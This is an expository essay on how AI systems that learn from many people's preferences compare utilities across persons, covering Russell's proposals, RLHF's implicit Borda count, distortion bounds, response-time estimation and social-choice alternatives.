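Everyday life gives some support to the claim about meaning. *Remarks on interpersonal utility theory* (1974) describes two children who want different soups for lunch. Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomatoes repulsive. His sister Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and doesn't much mind the chowder. Both accept this description, and neither seems to be talking nonsense. Russell cited no evidence, however, for his claim about the size of the differences.

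Two of his later essays, *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) and *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, list the interpersonal comparison of preferences among the problems still to be solved, and neither offers a new method. In a reply quoted in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he described the plurality of human values as "far from impossible to handle". His example, an AI that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities, assumes that those utilities can be measured on a common scale.

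### Weights that depend on predictions

Even with a common scale, someone would have to decide how much weight each person should get. Russell imagines Harriet coming home hungry to find her robot about to leave for Somalia, where people need its help more than she does. Nobody would buy such a robot, so he allows it some loyalty to its owner, with the amount perhaps depending on the price she paid. Differences in people's beliefs are another reason to depart from equal weights, and Russell and his colleagues proved a theorem about this.

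Harsanyi's result assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) dropped that assumption in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. They looked for plans that are Pareto optimal when each person judges them by their own beliefs. They proved that a machine following such a plan must multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person assigned to what the machine then observes.

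Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice puts the chance of rain at 0.9 while Bob puts it at 0.2. If it rains, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's becomes 0.9 to 0.2, or 4.5 to 1. If it stays dry, the ratio becomes 0.1 to 0.8, or 1 to 8. With the original utilities for X, Y and Z, the machine would choose Y under equal weights, X after rain and Z after a dry day.

The plan works like a bet that Alice and Bob both welcome beforehand. Alice expects to get X with probability 0.9, so the plan is worth 0.9 to her, compared with 0.5 for getting Y for certain. Bob expects to get Z with probability 0.8, so the plan is worth 0.8 to him, compared with 0.6 for Y.

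Critch and Russell had shown in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) that no fixed weights can produce this behaviour. In their example, a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right, each expects 27, which is more than the 20 they would get by sharing. A robot with fixed weights would prefer to give Alice the whole red cake only if she had at least two-thirds of the total weight. Bob would also need at least two-thirds for it to prefer giving him the whole green cake, but the two shares can't add up to more than one.

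Desai and colleagues also built a small simulation in which a machine moves across a grid towards one of two goals. One person wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that its moves never fail. The other wants goal 2 and believes that moves fail a fifth of the time. The machine set off towards goal 2, but after eight successful moves in a row it turned towards goal 1. In a second run, where moves could fail, its first move failed. The person who had thought this impossible immediately and permanently lost all weight in the machine's decisions. The researchers recognised that someone in that position may be tempted to abandon the agreement.

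Russell called the formula "inegalitarian-sounding", and it does favour better-informed people. It also requires Alice and Bob to know each other's beliefs at the start and still disagree. Its main limit for comparing utilities is that it specifies only how the weights should change. The factor of 4.5 is the same whatever units Alice and Bob use, but the starting weights depend on the units, as Harsanyi's do. The theorem leaves those weights to bargaining.

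### Learning the scale from behaviour

Russell's proposal depends on machines learning people's scales by watching them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues (2023) worked out how much different kinds of behaviour can reveal about a reward function, given unlimited data. A reward function assigns a number to each step of a task and so serves as a utility function. Error-free choices, with or without gambles, do not determine the multiplier here either. The scale can be recovered if people make mistakes in a particular random pattern, but only when the observer already knows how error-prone they are.

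This ambiguity is usually harmless for a machine with one owner. Skalse and colleagues considered only one reward function at a time. But the unknown multiplier matters when a machine adds Alice's rewards to Bob's. The machine's beliefs about the multiplier don't change, however long it watches error-free choices. To learn more, it needs an assumption that connects the scale to something it can observe, such as a brain response or the burden of a minute's wait.

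People who make sacrifices for others weigh their own losses against others' gains, but Russell's model of altruism shows that these choices don't give an observer a common scale for well-being. Russell wrote Bob's utility as Bob's own well-being plus a "caring factor" times Alice's well-being. With a factor of 0.5, Bob will give up one unit of his own well-being if Alice gains more than two. If the numbers that measure Alice's well-being are doubled, a factor of 0.25 predicts the same sacrifices. An observer therefore can't tell whether Bob cares a lot about Alice and her feelings are mild, or he cares only a little and her feelings are intense.

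A machine that can't learn the multiplier could try averaging over its possible values. Suppose it assigns equal probability to Alice's scale being a third of Bob's and three times Bob's. If it keeps Bob's numbers fixed, Alice's multiplier is either 1/3 or 3, which averages to about 1.67. If it keeps Alice's numbers fixed instead, Bob's multiplier is either 3 or 1/3, with the same average.

| Numbers kept fixed | X | Y | Z | Highest expected sum |
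|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's | 1.67 | 1.43 | 1 | X |
| Alice's | 1 | 1.5 | 1.67 | Z |

The machine has the same beliefs in both rows, but its choice depends on whose unit the programmer happened to use. The arithmetic resembles the two envelopes problem in philosophy. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and someone who averages carelessly will conclude that whichever envelope they hold, the other is worth 25% more.

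The discrepancy grows very large with Russell's rats. Suppose a rat's feelings are equally likely to be as strong as a person's or a thousandth as strong. A rat then counts for about half a person if we measure in human units, but a person counts for about 500 rats if we measure in rat units.

Averaging the logarithms of the multipliers would remove the inconsistency. It would give Alice a multiplier of 1 whichever unit the machine starts from, so Y wins. But the machine would no longer be maximising an expected sum, and its designers would have chosen the multiplier by formula. An ordinary average would be safe if the machine had a unit worth the same to everyone under both hypotheses, but finding such a unit was the original problem.

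Rough limits on the multiplier can still settle cases where one person has far more at stake than another. Suppose that, on equal scales, the man having the heart attack stands to lose ten thousand times as much as Harriet does over her ice cream. Even if the robot misjudges their scales by a factor of a hundred, his loss is still a hundred times larger, so it should stop and help him. But for Alice and Bob, knowing only that the multiplier lies between 1/3 and 3 leaves X, Y and Z all possible.

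## How systems trained on many people's choices compare them, 2020 to 2026

A machine that learns by watching people gives them a reason to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang, Russell and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people demonstrate what they want and then tries to maximise the sum of their utilities. Suppose Alice values options X, Y and Z at 1, 0.5 and 0, Bob values them at 0, 0.6 and 1, and the robot scales each person's utilities to total 1. If both are honest, Y wins with 0.71, against 0.67 for X and 0.63 for Z. But if Alice acts as though she cared only about X, X scores 1 and wins. Bob can do the same for Z. If both try it, X and Z tie, and a coin toss between them is worth 0.5 to each person, which is no better than Y for Alice and worse than Y for Bob.

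To study robots that learn from several people's demonstrations, Fickinger and colleagues adapted a theorem about voting that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. Their result applies to any method that uses no randomness, provided people care much more about what the robot does later than about the demonstrations themselves. Such a method must allow only two outcomes or let one person decide. Otherwise, at least one person's best strategy may depend on what others do. In a small simulated grid, a person did best by demonstrating honestly when the two people's tastes overlapped, and by distorting the demonstration when their tastes had nothing in common.

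People have less reason to lie if they have to live with their choices while they demonstrate, because they lose a little each time they pick a worse option to mislead the robot. Fickinger and colleagues proved that with long enough demonstrations, honesty becomes the best strategy under a simple voting rule. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea into a method that has no dictator and allows more than two outcomes.

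Even honest demonstrations can reveal too little. If Alice and Bob never make mistakes, Alice always chooses X and Bob always chooses Z, so the robot never learns that both of them like Y fairly well. It also doesn't learn Alice's multiplier. Fickinger and colleagues set the multiplier by assuming that everyone's utilities have the same total, much as in Sen's alternative to the 0–1 rule.

### Consistency as a measure of strength

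Most language models learn from many people by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer shows people pairs of outputs and asks which is better. The developer then fits a reward model, a function that scores outputs so as to predict these choices, and trains the language model to produce outputs that score well without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. The usual formula for predicting choices is the Bradley–Terry model. A person with utility function *u* picks A over B with probability

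1 / (1 + e^(−β(*u*(A) − *u*(B)))).

Here β is the noise parameter. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and the higher it is, the more consistently they pick the option with higher utility.

The formula depends only on the product of the noise parameter and the utility difference. Someone who prefers A to B by 0.9 and has a noise parameter of 10 makes the same choices as someone who prefers A by 0.3 and has a noise parameter of 30. Both products are 9, so both people pick B about once in 8,100 comparisons. This is why Skalse and colleagues' result requires the observer to already know how error-prone a person is.

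Analysts usually avoid this problem by giving everyone the same noise parameter. That assumption is itself an interpersonal comparison, because it implies that two people's gains are equal if both would pick the better option equally often, which is close to Edgeworth's unit of pleasure. But people can also choose consistently because they are experts or take more care. If Alice's noise parameter is really twice Bob's and an analyst uses Bob's for both, her estimated utilities are twice as large as they should be, and X wins instead of Y.

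Separate reward models for each user have the same difficulty. Poddar, Wan and colleagues built a system that infers a user's tastes from a few of that user's choices (*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, 2024). It predicted preferences 10–25% better than earlier methods. The learned rewards could differ greatly in scale between users, which made training harder, so the researchers bounded and rescaled them. If the system had to pick one output for Alice and Bob together, the rescaling would help determine whose preference prevailed.

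### Pooled choices and the Borda count

Standard RLHF pools everyone's choices and fits one reward model to them as if they all came from the same person, so it doesn't estimate individual utilities. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with unlimited data and a reward model that can give each output any score, this method ranks outputs by their Borda count, which here means ranking them by their average win rate against the other outputs. At the best fit, each output's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and the predicted rate rises with the output's score. The paper traces the key equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to RLHF.

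The Borda count can disagree with average utility. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 0.1 and 40% prefer B by 0.9. B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. Which option has the higher Borda count depends on how consistently people choose the one they prefer.

| Noise parameter, same for everyone | How often the majority picks A | How often A wins overall | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
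| 5 | 62% | 38% | B |
| 10 | 73% | 44% | B |
| 30 | 95% | 57% | A |

The minority almost always picks B. When the noise parameter is low, the majority often picks B too, which shows how little they care. When it is 30, the majority nearly always picks A, and the minority can still only vote for B, however strongly they prefer it. More careful annotators therefore make the result worse. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, preference learning gives too little weight to low-income students, a minority who care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, a form of US government aid.

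*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the same bias as a change in how much weight each person gets. Under some simplifying assumptions about the data, pooling gives the most weight to people whose choices vary and almost none to people who nearly always choose the same way. The shared noise parameter treats consistent people as having stronger preferences, but pooling then gives those preferences too little influence.

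Aouad and colleagues propose fitting the reward model only to the majority's choice in each pair. This recovers the ranking by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In simulations based on real users, the method cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. But it would still choose A in the 60/40 case, where the majority weakly prefers A and the minority strongly prefers the other option.

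Because the Borda count breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives, the result also depends on which outputs the developer compares. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example with three outputs and two equally common types of user. Raising the third output's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two. They found a similar effect in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider buying an electric car. The Borda winner was only the second or third choice of each group (Republicans, Democrats and everyone else), and modestly changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons produced a different winner.

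Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) showed in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that, under certain conditions, pooled RLHF has the same average effect on everyone as answering each query by picking an annotator at random and following that person's choice. This gives pooling one advantage. If annotators choose without error, none of them can gain by lying, because exaggerating a preference doesn't change a vote. But a method of this kind can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total utility.

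The loss was limited in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, dilemmas over whom to save, and language-model outputs. In none of them did a majority with weak preferences oppose a minority with strong ones, which is the damaging pattern. This is encouraging, but Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated each person's utilities from their own choices with a Bradley–Terry model, so people who felt strongly but answered carelessly would have appeared to feel weakly.

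### How much utility is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how large the loss can get. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations, so a distortion of 1 is perfect. They also studied Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce a mix of outputs that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other mix. It does this without giving outputs scores. The results below assume unlimited data and large noise parameters.

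| Method | If the model can change freely | If it must stay close to its earlier behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, at most a multiple of β² | Grows exponentially with β, or has no bound |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee average utility within a factor of less than β/2 of the best possible, where β is the noise parameter. When β is 30, some population will get no more than a fifteenth of the best average utility, whatever the method. For RLHF, this factor has no upper limit if the developer chooses the two outputs in a pair together instead of drawing them independently. Nash learning does better than RLHF in the worst case but not in every case. In the 60/40 example, it would also choose A, because A wins 57% of comparisons.

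These bounds require assumptions about scale. Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same noise parameter. They don't stretch each person's utilities to fill the range, so one person can still care more than another. Without a shared noise parameter, the 60/40 choices could also come from a majority that prefers A by 0.6 with a noise parameter of 5 and a minority that prefers B by 0.27 with a noise parameter of 100. The products are still 3 and 27, so every choice has the same probability. But average utility is now 0.25 higher for A, which makes RLHF's choice of A correct.

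A ratio also depends on where each scale has its zero. In the original 60/40 case, suppose each person's less-preferred option is worth 0. B then has an average utility of 0.36 and A has 0.06, so choosing A gives a ratio of 6. Shifting each person's scale so that their preferred option is worth 1 leaves their preferences unchanged, but the averages become 0.94 for B and 0.64 for A, and the ratio falls to about 1.5.

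Shirali and colleagues give a partial reason for maximising average utility rather than, say, the utility of the worst-off. They require that the social ranking be the same for every set of utilities consistent with people's choices. In their model, choices determine each type's utilities except for the zero point, so adding a constant to one type's utilities must not change the ranking. Under weak further conditions, only a weighted sum, plus perhaps a constant, meets this requirement. Rules that help the worst-off first or multiply people's utilities do not. This result closely parallels the earlier one for comparable gains.

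Shirali and colleagues call equal weights the natural choice and think any others would need a strong justification. But equal weights treat people equally only if the units of utility are right, and here the units come from the shared noise parameter. If each type could have its own unknown noise parameter, the scale of each type's utility would be undetermined, as well as its zero point. Even weighted sums would then fail the test unless all the weight went to one type, as in Sen's version of Arrow's theorem.

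### Response time

People's choices don't show whether they feel strongly or answer carefully, but their response times might. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology. In this model, a person comparing two options accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold, then chooses. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in utility, with random variation. The resulting choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a noise parameter equal to twice the threshold.

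Strong preferences and high thresholds both make a person's choices more consistent, but strong preferences also speed those choices up, while high thresholds slow them down. In the earlier example, one person prefers A by 0.9 with a noise parameter of 10 and a threshold of 5, and the other prefers it by 0.3 with a noise parameter of 30 and a threshold of 15. The model predicts average response times of about 5.6 units for the first person and 50 for the second, so timing their choices could easily distinguish them.

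Echenique and colleagues turn each answer into a number that is positive for one option and negative for the other. The number is far from zero for fast answers and close to zero for very slow ones. If the threshold is known, the average of these numbers is an unbiased estimate of the population's average utility difference, even if each person is anonymous and answers only once. They estimate the threshold from the fastest answers, since a high threshold makes these rare. They prove that the combined estimate approaches the true average as the data grow, which would bring distortion down to 1.

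In simulations where everybody had the same threshold, the response-time method's error kept shrinking with more data, while the error of a Bradley–Terry model fitted to choices alone levelled off. The researchers also tested both methods on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one up to a year later. They scored how closely each method matched the group's average trade-off between money and delay, with 1 meaning a perfect match. With 5,000 choices, the response-time method scored about 0.998, against about 0.994 for choices alone.

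That is a small improvement on an already good result, and it doesn't test whether response speed measures strength of feeling. Echenique and colleagues calculated their target average by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each participant and averaging the results, so more consistent people already counted for more in it. They also didn't test the method on language-model feedback, because standard datasets don't record response times.

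The theory also assumes that everyone has the same threshold. An appendix proves that if thresholds differ, the threshold estimate approaches the lowest one in the population. A cautious person's slow answers would then look like near indifference, and that person would lose influence. The error is small if thresholds are close together. If they vary with something researchers can observe, such as the type of task, a separate estimate for each group would help. But one answer from each anonymous person isn't enough to learn individual thresholds.

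Even a perfect measurement of each person's threshold would not determine the multiplier. Suppose Alice's mind runs twice as fast as the model assumes, so that she makes the same choices in half the time. The model would attribute some of her speed to strong preferences and make her utilities √2 (about 1.41) times too large. With that multiplier, X wins instead of Y. Using response times therefore requires assumptions about how people's minds work, in place of the assumption that people are equally consistent. Psychologists can test some of these new assumptions, which is some progress, but they can't observe whether equal drift means equal utility. People who learned that fast answers count for more could also gain influence by clicking faster.

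### Voting and negotiation

Perhaps a developer should hold a vote instead of trying to measure utility. Conitzer, Freedman, Russell and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, recommend using voting theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. They accept that, because of Arrow's theorem, a rule based on rankings must relax independence of irrelevant alternatives to avoid giving some people excessive power. Many rules do this, and they can give different results, as in this example with 23 voters.

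| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

C wins the Borda count with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A, if first place earns 2 points and second place earns 1. Under instant runoff, C has the fewest first-place votes and drops out, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The ranked pairs rule breaks this cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, the one for A over B, so B wins.

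Voting can avoid interpersonal comparisons, depending on the rule and on what its supporters claim for it. The Borda count makes these comparisons by formula, since it treats each step in one person's ranking as equal to each step in anyone else's. Majority voting doesn't need them, because a developer can defend it on the grounds that everyone deserves an equal say, without claiming that everyone has an equal amount at stake. But when majority voting chooses A in the 60/40 case, the developer can't say whether A did more good than B would have.

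Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject aggregate preferences as the goal of alignment. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and may have no fixed rate for trading one value against another. If so, a person may not have a single utility function to compare with anyone else's. They also point out that annotators who judge an output by a particular standard, such as helpfulness, aren't stating what they prefer all things considered. They propose instead that AI systems follow norms suited to their roles, such as general-purpose assistant. The people affected would negotiate these norms, and different systems could follow different ones.

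Negotiation can sometimes settle a dispute without comparing one person's utility with another's. Suppose Alice and Bob get W if they can't agree, and W is worth 0.4 to her and 0.5 to him, as it was at first. Y is the only option that both prefer to W, so they can agree on it without asking who gains more. But if W is worth −1 to Alice and 0 to Bob, both would accept either Y or Z. Bob can hold out for Z because Alice has more to fear, on her own scale, if the talks fail. A mediator who thought this unfair would need some other reason to favour Y.

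Tan and colleagues suggest asking people for egalitarian or prioritarian judgements, which give special concern to those who are worse off, or for principles that everyone could accept. Egalitarian and prioritarian judgements require some idea of who is worse off, so participants would make the comparisons themselves. But they could discuss them openly and challenge one another, which annotators can't do when the comparison is built into a shared noise parameter.
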